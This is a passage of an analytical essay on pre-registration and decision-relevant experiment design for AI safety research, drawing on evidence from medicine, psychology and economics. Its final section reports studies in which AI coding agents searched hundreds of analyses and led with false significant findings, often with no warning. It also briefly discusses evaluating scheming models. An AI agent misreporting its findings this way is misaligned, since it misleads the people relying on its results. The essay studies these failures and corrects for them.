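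AI developers have tried something similar for more consequential decisions. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he recalls that the aim was for a company to say that training a model with a certain capability is unsafe unless certain safeguards are in place, and then to work hard to have them ready. He has called these if-then commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

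Anthropic's current version is looser than the original idea. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It does promise to delay development as needed in one scenario, where it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

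GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as basically giving up on hard commitments in favour of arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. A commenter under *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment. Both sides have a point, since a rule that its author will not follow gives an experiment no more value than no rule.

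The policy's threshold for automated AI research shows that a numerical rule can still leave room for disagreement. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

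More access did not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner adds that the company was still "evaluating the implications". A three-region rule would have helped here because it would have specified in advance what to do at 1.97.

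The policy does attach some definite actions to the threshold. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version is heavily redacted. Other decisions are less specified. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition includes a date and an action but doesn't specify how progress would be measured.

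One of Anthropic's smaller goals looks more like a task specification. In February 2026 the company promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that would be at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the baseline, a target date of 1 January 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic later compared its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. The test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement, but readers can compare the claim with the original promise.

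A task specification should name a decision that somebody controls, such as which of two monitors to use from March. A single experiment can settle that choice, whereas the decision whether to release the next model may depend on competitors, customers and evidence from many other studies.

### When the measure is a proxy

The calculations so far assume that the 80% power and 5% false-positive rate apply to the question the company cares about. Bowkis and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt this. Researchers cannot safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on proxies such as honesty benchmarks and models trained to misbehave. They then have to infer real behaviour from the proxy, and Bowkis and colleagues consider human judgement unreliable at this step.

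The worked example can show how much depends on it. Suppose the test measures deceptive answers on a benchmark, and let r be the chance that a change with no effect in real use improves the benchmark anyway, perhaps by teaching the model to recognise the benchmark's style. Suppose also that a change that does work always improves the benchmark. The false-positive rate for the claim that matters is then 0.05 + 0.75r, and the value of the test is

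1.3 − 2.1r, or zero if that is negative

The test is worth about 1.1 if r is 0.1, 0.7 if r is 0.3, and nothing if r is above about 0.62. With r at 0.3, even an unlimited number of benchmark questions would raise the value only to 0.96, and if r is above 0.64, the benchmark is useless for this decision at any sample size. Neither more data nor pre-registration reduces r.

Iskandar's paper offers a method for using probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. The analyst lists every value that the evidence allows, calculates the value of information for each, and reports the lowest and highest results. If reviewers agree only that r is between 0.1 and 0.7, the test is worth between 0 and 1.1 units. The test costs 0.5 units, so whether to run it depends on where r falls in that range, which they haven't settled. If they can narrow r to between 0.1 and 0.3, the test is worth between 0.7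 and 1.1 units, so they should run it whichever value in that range is correct.

The analyst can also choose a rule for acting under this uncertainty, and Iskandar says to choose it before anyone sees the results. A cautious rule called Γ-maximin picks the policy with the highest average payoff in the worst case. With r between 0.1 and 0.7, adopting after a positive result could lose 0.17 on average, so a company following this rule would never adopt because of this test and would have no reason to run it.

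A range helps when experts know that they disagree, but not when they share a mistake. If every reviewer puts r below 0.3 and the true value is 0.7, the whole range is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that entire fields have made such mistakes, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an aether. Physicists corrected that error because later experiments exposed it. In alignment, the first clear sign of an overoptimistic safety assessment might be harm done by a deployed model.

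A company can gather some evidence about r by comparing the benchmark gains from earlier training changes with the rates of deception later found in real use. This evidence would be limited to current models and to deception that somebody noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods tested on weaker models may fail on superhuman ones. The objection is therefore strongest for claims about the safety of future systems and weaker for the choice between two monitors today, since the company can eventually check how the chosen monitor performs.

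Writing down a value for r in the specification, such as 0.3, also prevents the author from changing their judgment of how realistic the benchmark is to suit the result.

### When experiments share their errors

The same paper raises a second problem, that studies can share errors, which grows as agents produce more studies. Suppose two tests of the training change both come out positive. If their errors are independent, the probability that the change works rises from 0.3 to 0.99. If the second test would always repeat the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 0.87, its value after the first test. If the second test has an even chance of copying the first and is otherwise independent, the probability is 0.92.

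At the original stakes the distinction makes no difference, because a probability of 0.87 is already enough for adoption. After a positive first result, a second test of the same kind would be worthless, because even a negative result would leave the probability at 0.59, which is still high enough to adopt.

The difference between independent and copied results matters when adopting a change that doesn't work would do serious harm. Suppose the company would lose 100 units instead of 4, because it would go on to release an unsafe model. It should then adopt the change only if the probability that it works is at least about 0.94. Two positive results would justify adoption if they were independent, but not if one were a copy of the other. A company that mistook copies for independent evidence would lose about 2 units per decision on average, compared with doing nothing.

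Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with ten papers that each find evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Together the papers look overwhelming, unless they all depend on one assumption about how such models work. In the training example, ten independent positive results would make it practically certain that the change works. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on a false assumption that makes every one of them positive. Then the probability that the change works is 0.71 after one positive result but only 0.46 after ten. The probability falls because ten sound tests with 80% power would all succeed only 11% of the time even if the change worked, so complete agreement is a sign that something is wrong with the tests.

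Research agents are especially prone to this problem. Copies of the same model share weights and training data and tend to reason alike, and Bowkis and colleagues add that the agents' human reviewers share biases too. Running the same specification on ten copies of an agent mainly reduces random noise. An experiment that uses a different method or tests the shared assumption directly would usually be worth more. A specification can help by listing the assumptions an experiment shares with earlier ones, although it will omit any that its writer has not noticed.

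Bowkis and colleagues include judging which research directions are worth pursuing among the tasks that people find hard to supervise. An agent that supplies the starting probability, the error rates and r can make almost any project look valuable. Studies that compare models' forecasts with real results, discussed later, provide some evidence on whether models can judge the worth of a proposal.

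### Research that informs no decision anyone can name

Much basic research would fail a strict test of decision relevance. A researcher studying how language models represent truth and falsehood may have no action in mind, and the most useful consequence of the work may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Requiring a decision rule could push researchers towards small, practical questions or encourage them to invent a decision just to meet the requirement.

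*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes Lindley's measure as a way to compare designs when the purpose is simply to learn about a phenomenon. The measure also fits into decision theory as a special case. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that it equals the value of an experiment when the "decision" is to state a probability and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards accuracy.

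Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In the worked example, the company starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the change works. On average, the careful test removes 0.43 bits, and the test with 80% power and 54% false positives removes 0.05. At a starting probability of 0.95, the careful test still removes 0.09 bits on average, even though it could not change the decision.

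These figures also show that the measure is a weak filter. Nearly every experiment provides some information, so the measure can rank studies of the same question but will seldom rule one out. It also ignores how much the answer matters. Learning which of sixteen equally likely greetings a model uses most often yields four bits, while learning whether it would sabotage its developers yields at most one bit.

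Researchers sometimes need a good estimate without having a particular decision in mind. Jackson and colleagues studied a model that combines surveys, registers and expert opinion to estimate how common HIV is among men who have sex with men in London. Because many later policies might draw on the estimate, they scored possible new data by how much it would reduce the estimate's variance, rather than by its effect on one policy. They also found which sources of uncertainty mattered most. An AI safety team could score experiments by how much they would reduce the variance of its estimate of how often a model deceives users, if it expects several decisions to depend on that rate.

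Blackwell's theorem makes it possible to compare some experiments without specifying a decision or score. If one experiment's results are a noisier version of another's, the less noisy experiment is at least as good for every purpose. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way, including the careful test and the searching agent's test with 95% power.

Authors often overlook one decision their experiment could inform, which is what to study next. For example, an experiment on how models represent truth could determine whether a team spends another three months on the approach, and the team can write down in advance which results would lead it to continue. If the author cannot name even a follow-up that depends on the result, the work fits better under the specification's heading for free exploration, with a fixed budget and no claim to have tested anything.

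## Evidence from medicine, psychology and economics

Medical researchers have registered trials in large numbers since the early 2000s, and many psychologists and economists have registered studies since 2011. These registrations are the longest record of what happens when people write down a plan before seeing the results. They are mainly evidence about honest reporting, because hardly anyone has measured whether registered studies inform more decisions.

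### How registration became normal

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that opened in 2000. For each trial, researchers enter its purpose, design, rules for who can take part and primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. Many teams did not register their trials until the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would reject trials that started enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 without registering first. In 2007 Congress made registration mandatory for more trials and required many sponsors to post their results.

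In the mid-1970s, Martin Johnson started a scheme at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* under which the journal reviewed papers before anyone had collected the data (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019, *Registered reports*). Mainstream psychologists took up registration later, after 2011, the year Simmons and colleagues published their simulations of false positives and a leading journal printed nine experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show psychic ability.

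The journal *Cortex* launched the modern registered report in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains, authors submit their introduction and methods before collecting data. If the reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. In ordinary pre-registration, authors upload a plan without peer review or a promise of publication, and some journals print a badge on the paper.

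Economists have had a register for randomised trials since 2013. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, counted the papers with a pre-registered experiment in 19 leading journals and found seven in 2017 and at least 179 in 2023. Of the 519 experimental economists they surveyed, 86% had pre-registered at least one study, mostly to signal credibility or to satisfy a journal. Fewer than a quarter wanted their professional association to make pre-registration compulsory.

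### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute at more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

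Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same as the earlier rate.

This is suggestive, but more than registration changed between the two periods. Stronger comparison treatments do not explain the difference, because about 60% of trials in both periods compared the drug with a placebo. Unpublished failures cannot explain much of the earlier success rate either, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute helped run nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators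 had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change.

The dates in their tables give another reason for caution, because funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the register did not yet exist. Only one of those 18 showed a benefit. Registering partway through could still have stopped investigators from swapping outcomes when reporting results, but it cannot have influenced the trials' design.

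One of the later trials also shows why a disappointing result can be worth paying for. The Women's Health Initiative tested oestrogen plus progestin, which many women were taking after menopause, and found that the combination increased heart disease. An economic analysis cited by Kaplan and Irvin estimated that the trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent on it. The result was valuable because doctors and patients changed their treatment decisions in response.

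### Registered reports compared with ordinary papers

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and in 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The 96% is suspiciously high even without a comparison. If every hypothesis in those papers were true, studies with 80% power would still confirm only 80% of them, and psychology experiments often have less power than that. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which may explain part of the excess. The rest suggests selection in the analysis, in what authors submit or in what journals accept. Honest reporting would produce roughly 44% at 80% power if half the hypotheses were true.

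The format may not account for the whole 52-point gap. Authors who know that the journal will publish any result may be more willing to test an unlikely hypothesis, or to repeat a famous experiment that many people doubt. Registered reports would then contain more false hypotheses than ordinary papers, and fewer positive results, even if nobody p-hacked.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, using 19 criteria. They rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of the methods and analysis, and did not rate the ordinary papers higher on any criterion. They found no difference in novelty or creativity, despite a common worry that the format makes research dull.

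### The dispute over 193 pairs of psychology studies

Registered reports combine a locked plan with outside review and guaranteed publication. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded them to isolate the effect of the plan. It matched each of 193 psychology studies that had earned a pre-registration badge or prize with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature.

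People on both sides of the argument can find support in this paper. Conway (2026), in *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, recalls citing it as evidence that pre-registration did not improve scientific reporting, and wondering whether the whole movement should be "fired". Supporters can quote the abstract, which credits pre-registration with benefits for statistical power and impact. (A separate 2024 paper with the same lead author, on how closely studies follow their plans, is easy to confuse with it.)

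| What van den Akker and colleagues measured | Pre-registered | Not pre-registered | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive results | 69% | 68% | No |
| Average effect size (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 | No |
| Share of p-values with an error that changes the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% | No |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% | Yes |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 | Yes |
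| Average time in review | 258 days | 269 days | No |

The pre-registered studies were better planned. The researchers more often calculated how much data they needed, and they collected more of it. Van den Akker and colleagues had also predicted that pre-registered studies would have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but they found no convincing evidence of any of these. They concluded that their study does not provide good evidence that pre-registration prevents p-hacking.

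That is weaker than evidence that pre-registration fails to prevent p-hacking. The 99% interval for the difference in positive results is wide. If the unregistered rate is 68%, the registered rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 79%, so the study could have missed a useful reduction. The team also counted results differently in the two groups. For registered studies, they looked up each hypothesis in the plan and took the first matching result in the paper. Unregistered studies had no plan, so the team counted every result not labelled as exploratory or as a check. That count includes minor results, which are probably less often positive than a paper's main claim. Including them may explain why the unregistered rate is so much lower than the 96% in *An Excess of Positive Results*.

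Other comparisons did find smaller effects or fewer positive results in pre-registered studies. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (2019), Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.16 in pre-registered papers and 0.36 in the rest. Van den Akker and colleagues report that 64% of results were positive in that study's pre-registered sample, against 79% in the rest, and that a study by Toth and colleagues found 48% against 66%. Both pre-registered samples included registered reports, which would lower their figures because the journals had promised to publish negative results. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of work linking brain measures to psychological traits, found at least one significant association in 81% of 26 pre-registered studies and 97% of 489 others. The pre-registered group was small and included a few replications, so that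 gap may reflect who registers and what they choose to study. The pre-registered studies in that review also did not have larger samples, so the benefit of larger samples that van den Akker and colleagues found does not appear everywhere.

The 193 pairs support the claim that researchers who preregister their studies plan their samples better, but they don't show how much an unreviewed plan restrains p-hacking.

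Van den Akker and colleagues also show how to depart from a plan. They realised late that registered predictions of no effect did not belong in the comparison, so they removed them, disclosed the change, and reported the planned analysis alongside the revised one. The two analyses gave almost identical answers, which shows that the change did not produce the result.

### Registration with and without a detailed plan

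In economics, researchers can study registration separately from planning, because the economists' register requires only a few details and makes a full analysis plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles that reported randomised trials in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 articles as pre-registered, and 44 of those had a plan attached.

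Their main tool was the caliper test, which compares how many results fall just above the threshold for significance with how many fall just below it. If nobody manipulates or selects results, the two numbers should be similar. A surplus just above the threshold suggests that some authors adjusted their analyses until the results were significant, or that journals rejected papers whose results were not.

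Registration alone made no detectable difference. Results near the 5% threshold were about two percentage points less likely to be significant in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference well within the range of chance. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that a significant result multiplied the odds of publication by 1.65 for registered trials and 1.67 for unregistered ones.

Among registered trials, results near the significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in trials with a plan, compared with 2.09 times in trials without one. The abstract presents this as evidence that plans reduce p-hacking.

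That reading is less secure because, according to a footnote, trials with a plan did not do significantly better on the caliper test than unregistered trials. Trials registered without a plan stand out, and they may include some that researchers registered only because a journal required it. Brodeur and colleagues had not pre-registered this part of their analysis, and they label it exploratory. The difference also disappeared at the 10% threshold.

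The team read the registrations closely and found reasons why registration alone might achieve so little. Some researchers registered outcomes as vague as "health outcomes", which almost any later measure would fit. About a third of the results in pre-registered articles were for unregistered outcomes, and eight articles reported no registered outcome at all. The team counted a trial as pre-registered if it was registered before it ended, but only 29 articles would have qualified if the deadline had been the start of the trial. By January 2020 the register held more than 2,165 trials, of which only 1,153 were pre-registered.

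Brodeur and colleagues found no clear link between how specifically a pre-registration described its outcomes and how many results clustered just past the threshold for significance at the 5% level. One would expect this if researchers turn to the choices the plan leaves open, since a plan can define an outcome precisely without fixing the exclusions, control variables or statistical model.

### How closely researchers follow their plans

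A plan protects readers only if the researchers follow it or admit that they did not. In medicine, the best-known failure is outcome switching, where investigators drop or demote an outcome they named in advance, or add a new one, without saying so in the trial report.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a reporting guideline that lets investigators change outcomes if they declare the change, and the team counted any declared change as correct. Of the 67 trials, 58 still had undeclared discrepancies. Investigators had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new, and each added another chance of a false positive.

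The team then tested whether the journals would correct the record. They sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* printed most but took an average of 150 days. Some editors did not accept the standard their journals had endorsed. Editors at the *New England Journal* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if the main results did not change.

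Psychologists did no better at first. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first papers to earn a pre-registration badge in *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan left out basic details such as the sample size. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. Each of the remaining 24 contained at least one deviation that its authors had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

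The 24 studies were not necessarily p-hacked, because Claesen and colleagues did not grade how serious the deviations were. Some were trivial. Several authors had left the removal of duplicate internet addresses out of either the plan or the paper because they considered it standard practice, and others had changed an analysis at a reviewer's request. The journal had not reviewed the plans, and authors had no agreed standard for what to disclose. Claesen and colleagues also cite a study of 20 pre-registered gambling papers. Between 2017 and 2020, the plans became more specific and authors followed them more closely, although 65% of the papers contained undisclosed deviations.

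A more embarrassing case is a paper that many people had taken as proof that these reforms work. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 16 new findings had held up unusually well in repeat experiments, and they credited pre-registration, large samples and other good practices. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* (2023) cited the 86% replication rate as a sign that pre-registration and similar techniques can "drastically increase" replication.

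Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer challenged the paper, and the journal retracted it in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the paper claimed pre-registration for measures and analyses that lacked it. Another concern was "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The retraction does not show that pre-registration hurts replication, but it removes a prominent piece of evidence that it helps. It also shows that a false claim of pre-registration can get through peer review before anybody compares it with the plan, even in a paper about research reform written by specialists in the subject.

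Checking papers against their registered plans by hand is slow. The COMPare team spent between one and seven hours on each trial. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, 70% of economists said they looked at the registered plan at least some of the time when reviewing a paper, but they disagreed about whose job it was to check. Software that compares papers with plans, covered in a later section, could reduce the work.

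### Animal studies and the question of effort

Registration is newer in laboratory biology. A 2026 preprint titled *Preregistration Works* compared how fully methods were reported in 22 pre-registered animal studies, 13 other papers by the same authors, and 20 papers from the same journals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pre-registered studies averaged 0.79, the same authors' other papers 0.64, and the papers from the same journals 0.59.

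Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, object that the preprint's title overstates what its data show. Comparing authors with themselves removes some differences between careful and careless teams, but a team may register its most rigorous project or may have improved its reporting over the years. They also question whether a checklist of basic reporting items is a good measure of whether an experiment is sound, since a paper can describe a weak design in full. They think the preprint underplays its finding that authors failed to disclose 21.5% of their deviations from the plan and gave a justification for only 3.4%.

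Few life scientists preregister their studies so far. In *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026) accept that preregistration can make published research more credible, and ask what limits its use and whether the format could suit experimental biologists better. In a survey by Imai and colleagues, economists' main reasons for not preregistering were the time it takes and the need to explore the data.

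Both reasons are stronger for some projects than for others. A laboratory that runs a dozen quick experiments, each suggested by the one before, could spend longer writing plans than doing the work, and would abandon most of the plans. A large animal study that will determine whether a company starts testing a drug in people is a much better candidate for pre-registration, because the team knows what it wants to measure, a misleading result would be expensive, and a few days of planning add little to the total cost.

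### Registered reports in AI research

In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, the column on AI journals mentioned earlier, Gundersen (2021) concludes that he cannot make a case against them. None of the 20 top-ranked AI journals he checked accepted registered reports, although 18 encouraged authors to share code and data.

Gundersen accepts that the format has limits. Theoretical work has no experiment to register, and exploratory work has no hypothesis yet. An extra round of review delays projects whose authors are racing to publish first. Most AI researchers also publish at annual conferences, which have one deadline and one round of review. A conference with several rounds could accept a plan in one round and the results in a later one, but authors who missed the last deadline would leave a plan with no findings.

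Gundersen then rejects several excuses for ignoring registered reports. He argues that AI research is not mostly theoretical, since 81% of papers at the top conferences report experiments. He also argues that the field is not yet rigorous enough, since other researchers had failed to reproduce many results on recommender systems and had found that several supposed improvements to image-generating networks were not improvements. Some people might say that psychologists invented registered reports for a problem computer scientists do not have, because computers are deterministic. Gundersen answers that much AI research also involves people and society, so it shares the difficulties of studying them. Vaccaro's anchoring experiments, where the choice of prompt and model could reverse the result, suggest that the problem exists even when no people are involved.

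The objection about delay is stronger now than it was in 2021. The ordinary psychology papers in van den Akker and colleagues' sample spent around 260 days in review. If an agent can run an experiment in an afternoon, waiting even a tenth of that for approval would take up most of the project's time, and the developer might replace the model before the results came out.

But most of the benefit of registered reports does not require a journal. A colleague with no stake in the hypothesis could read a two-page task specification in an hour and point out a missing baseline before the agent starts. A company could also commit to circulating the result internally whatever it is, which would protect its decisions from selective reporting, as guaranteed publication protects the literature. Full registered reports would then make sense for the few experiments that outsiders need to trust, such as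 a test a developer cites as evidence that a model is safe to release.

### Which features seem to matter

These studies compare researchers who volunteered to register with everyone else, or one period with another. None assigned researchers to register at random. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that people who register may be more junior or more conscientious, and such people might produce more careful papers even without registering. This bias would usually make registration look better than it is. It could also make registration look worse than it is, if authors register mainly when they expect hostile readers or when a journal forces them to.

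With that reservation, the case for detailed plans is reasonable but indirect. The economics results favour a full plan over a bare entry, and a vague plan is also hard to check. In the gambling papers that Claesen and colleagues cite, assessors could not tell whether the plan had been followed in about 41% of their judgements, because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, gave too little detail. Claesen and colleagues gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so an author who specified almost nothing could avoid being counted as deviating.

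Review before the results are known has the largest gap in its favour, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the promise to publish that comes with it. Reviewers can improve a design and close loopholes in the analysis, while the promise removes the reward for a positive result. In Schäfer and Schwarz's sample, registered reports had slightly smaller effects than other pre-registered papers (0.18 compared with 0.22), but with only 16 registered reports, the difference could easily be chance. Someone writing specifications for research agents would do well to copy both the early review and the promise, since either might be responsible for the gap.

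Most of the evidence for checking papers against their plans comes from cases where nobody checked. Despite registers, laws and a reporting guideline, investigators switched outcomes in most of the medical trials that Goldacre and colleagues read. Claesen and colleagues recommend that reviewers compare each paper with its plan, and suspect that registered reports work better than preregistration badges partly because someone makes that comparison. However, they cite a survey that found some journals had not made the accepted plans for registered reports available.

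Brodeur and colleagues note that most economists who attached a detailed plan did so by choice. They warn that the link between plans and credible results might weaken if journals required a plan from everyone, since reluctant authors could comply with one that constrains nothing. A research agent cannot choose whether to receive a task specification, so evidence from human volunteers may not predict how it will behave. However, developers can randomly give some copies of an agent a locked plan, let the others work without one, and compare what they report.

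## Controlled tests of how AI agents analyse data and test hypotheses

A locked plan is worth imposing on research agents only if they have the faults it is meant to prevent. Researchers can test for those faults directly by giving fresh copies of an agent a dataset for which the true answer is already known. Most of the experiments described here gave social science data to coding agents, which are AI systems that read files and write and run programs.

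The results depend on the model and can go out of date within months. Miao, Pritchard and Zou reported in 2026 that agents told to hold pro- or anti-immigration views tended to produce estimates that supported those views. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich repeated the experiment in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model from the original study, 59% of the usable analyses were significant in the direction of the assigned view. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none were.

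### The search for a compelling finding

The newer models still searched for significant results when a team asked for something striking. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an invented job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and covered nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and psychological distress, six and twelve months after the programme. The researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They also told it to explore the data as it saw fit, explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. A codebook fixed the type of regression, but the agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables.

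| Agent | Reports that led with a result significant at 5% | Of those, opening said the finding fails | Of those, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Median number of tests the agent said it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1% | 85% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 18% | 70% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 65% | 31% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 54% | 35% | 378 |

Every one of these significant results was false. The two Claude models ran the most tests but were more open about them, and more than half of their reports of significant results warned in the opening that the finding did not hold up. About 97% of GPT-6-Luna's reports, 72% of GPT-6.1-Sol's and a quarter of each Claude model's led with a false finding without this warning. The warnings help people who read the opening, but not those who collect the p-values automatically, because no agent ever returned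 a corrected p-value as its main result.

The excess significant results came from choosing an analysis after looking at the data, not from faults in the individual tests. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for trials like these and ran them on new data with no effect. Of the results, 4 to 6% were significant, which is the rate expected of valid tests.

The result was the same with real data. The team took three published studies, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment labels in the first two and added an imaginary treatment to the third, so there was again no treatment effect to find. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

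In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 analysis sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, based on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. Gunsilius and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agents' choices depend on how the prompt is worded. That is a safer conclusion than that agents do not p-hack, since an agent that refuses an explicit request may still search through analyses for a compelling result when politely asked for one.

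Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in roughly this way in another experiment, in which the agents analysed a well-known 1992 survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania that economists had used to study the minimum wage. This time the instructions openly asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". Sonnet declined to lead with that finding in 97% of its runs. It chose the same analysis about 90% of the time, whether or not that analysis looked favourable. Three GPT models were nearly twice as likely to choose their analysis when it looked favourable as when it did not. Sonnet named the original study in 19% of its sessions, but disguising the data barely changed its behaviour. However, Sonnet had led with false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so its good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

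### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues rerun an AI agent on slightly different data to measure how much its choice of analysis depended on the result, then adjust the p-value accordingly.

1. The agent analyses the full data once. It returns its chosen analysis, the p-value (call it u) and a program that repeats exactly that analysis.
2. Researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run the program on each one. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is u or lower, and unfavourable otherwise.
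3. They give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent with the original instructions, and record whether it chooses the same analysis. Let a₁ be the share of copies that do so on favourable subsamples, and a₀ the share on unfavourable ones.
4. They calculate the selection multiplier, λ = a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀), and multiply the original p-value by it.

If there is no effect, a valid p-value is at most u with probability u. The denominator is therefore the overall chance that the agent chooses this analysis, and λ is the factor by which that chance rises when the result looks good. An agent that ignores the results has a λ of 1, so its p-value stays the same.

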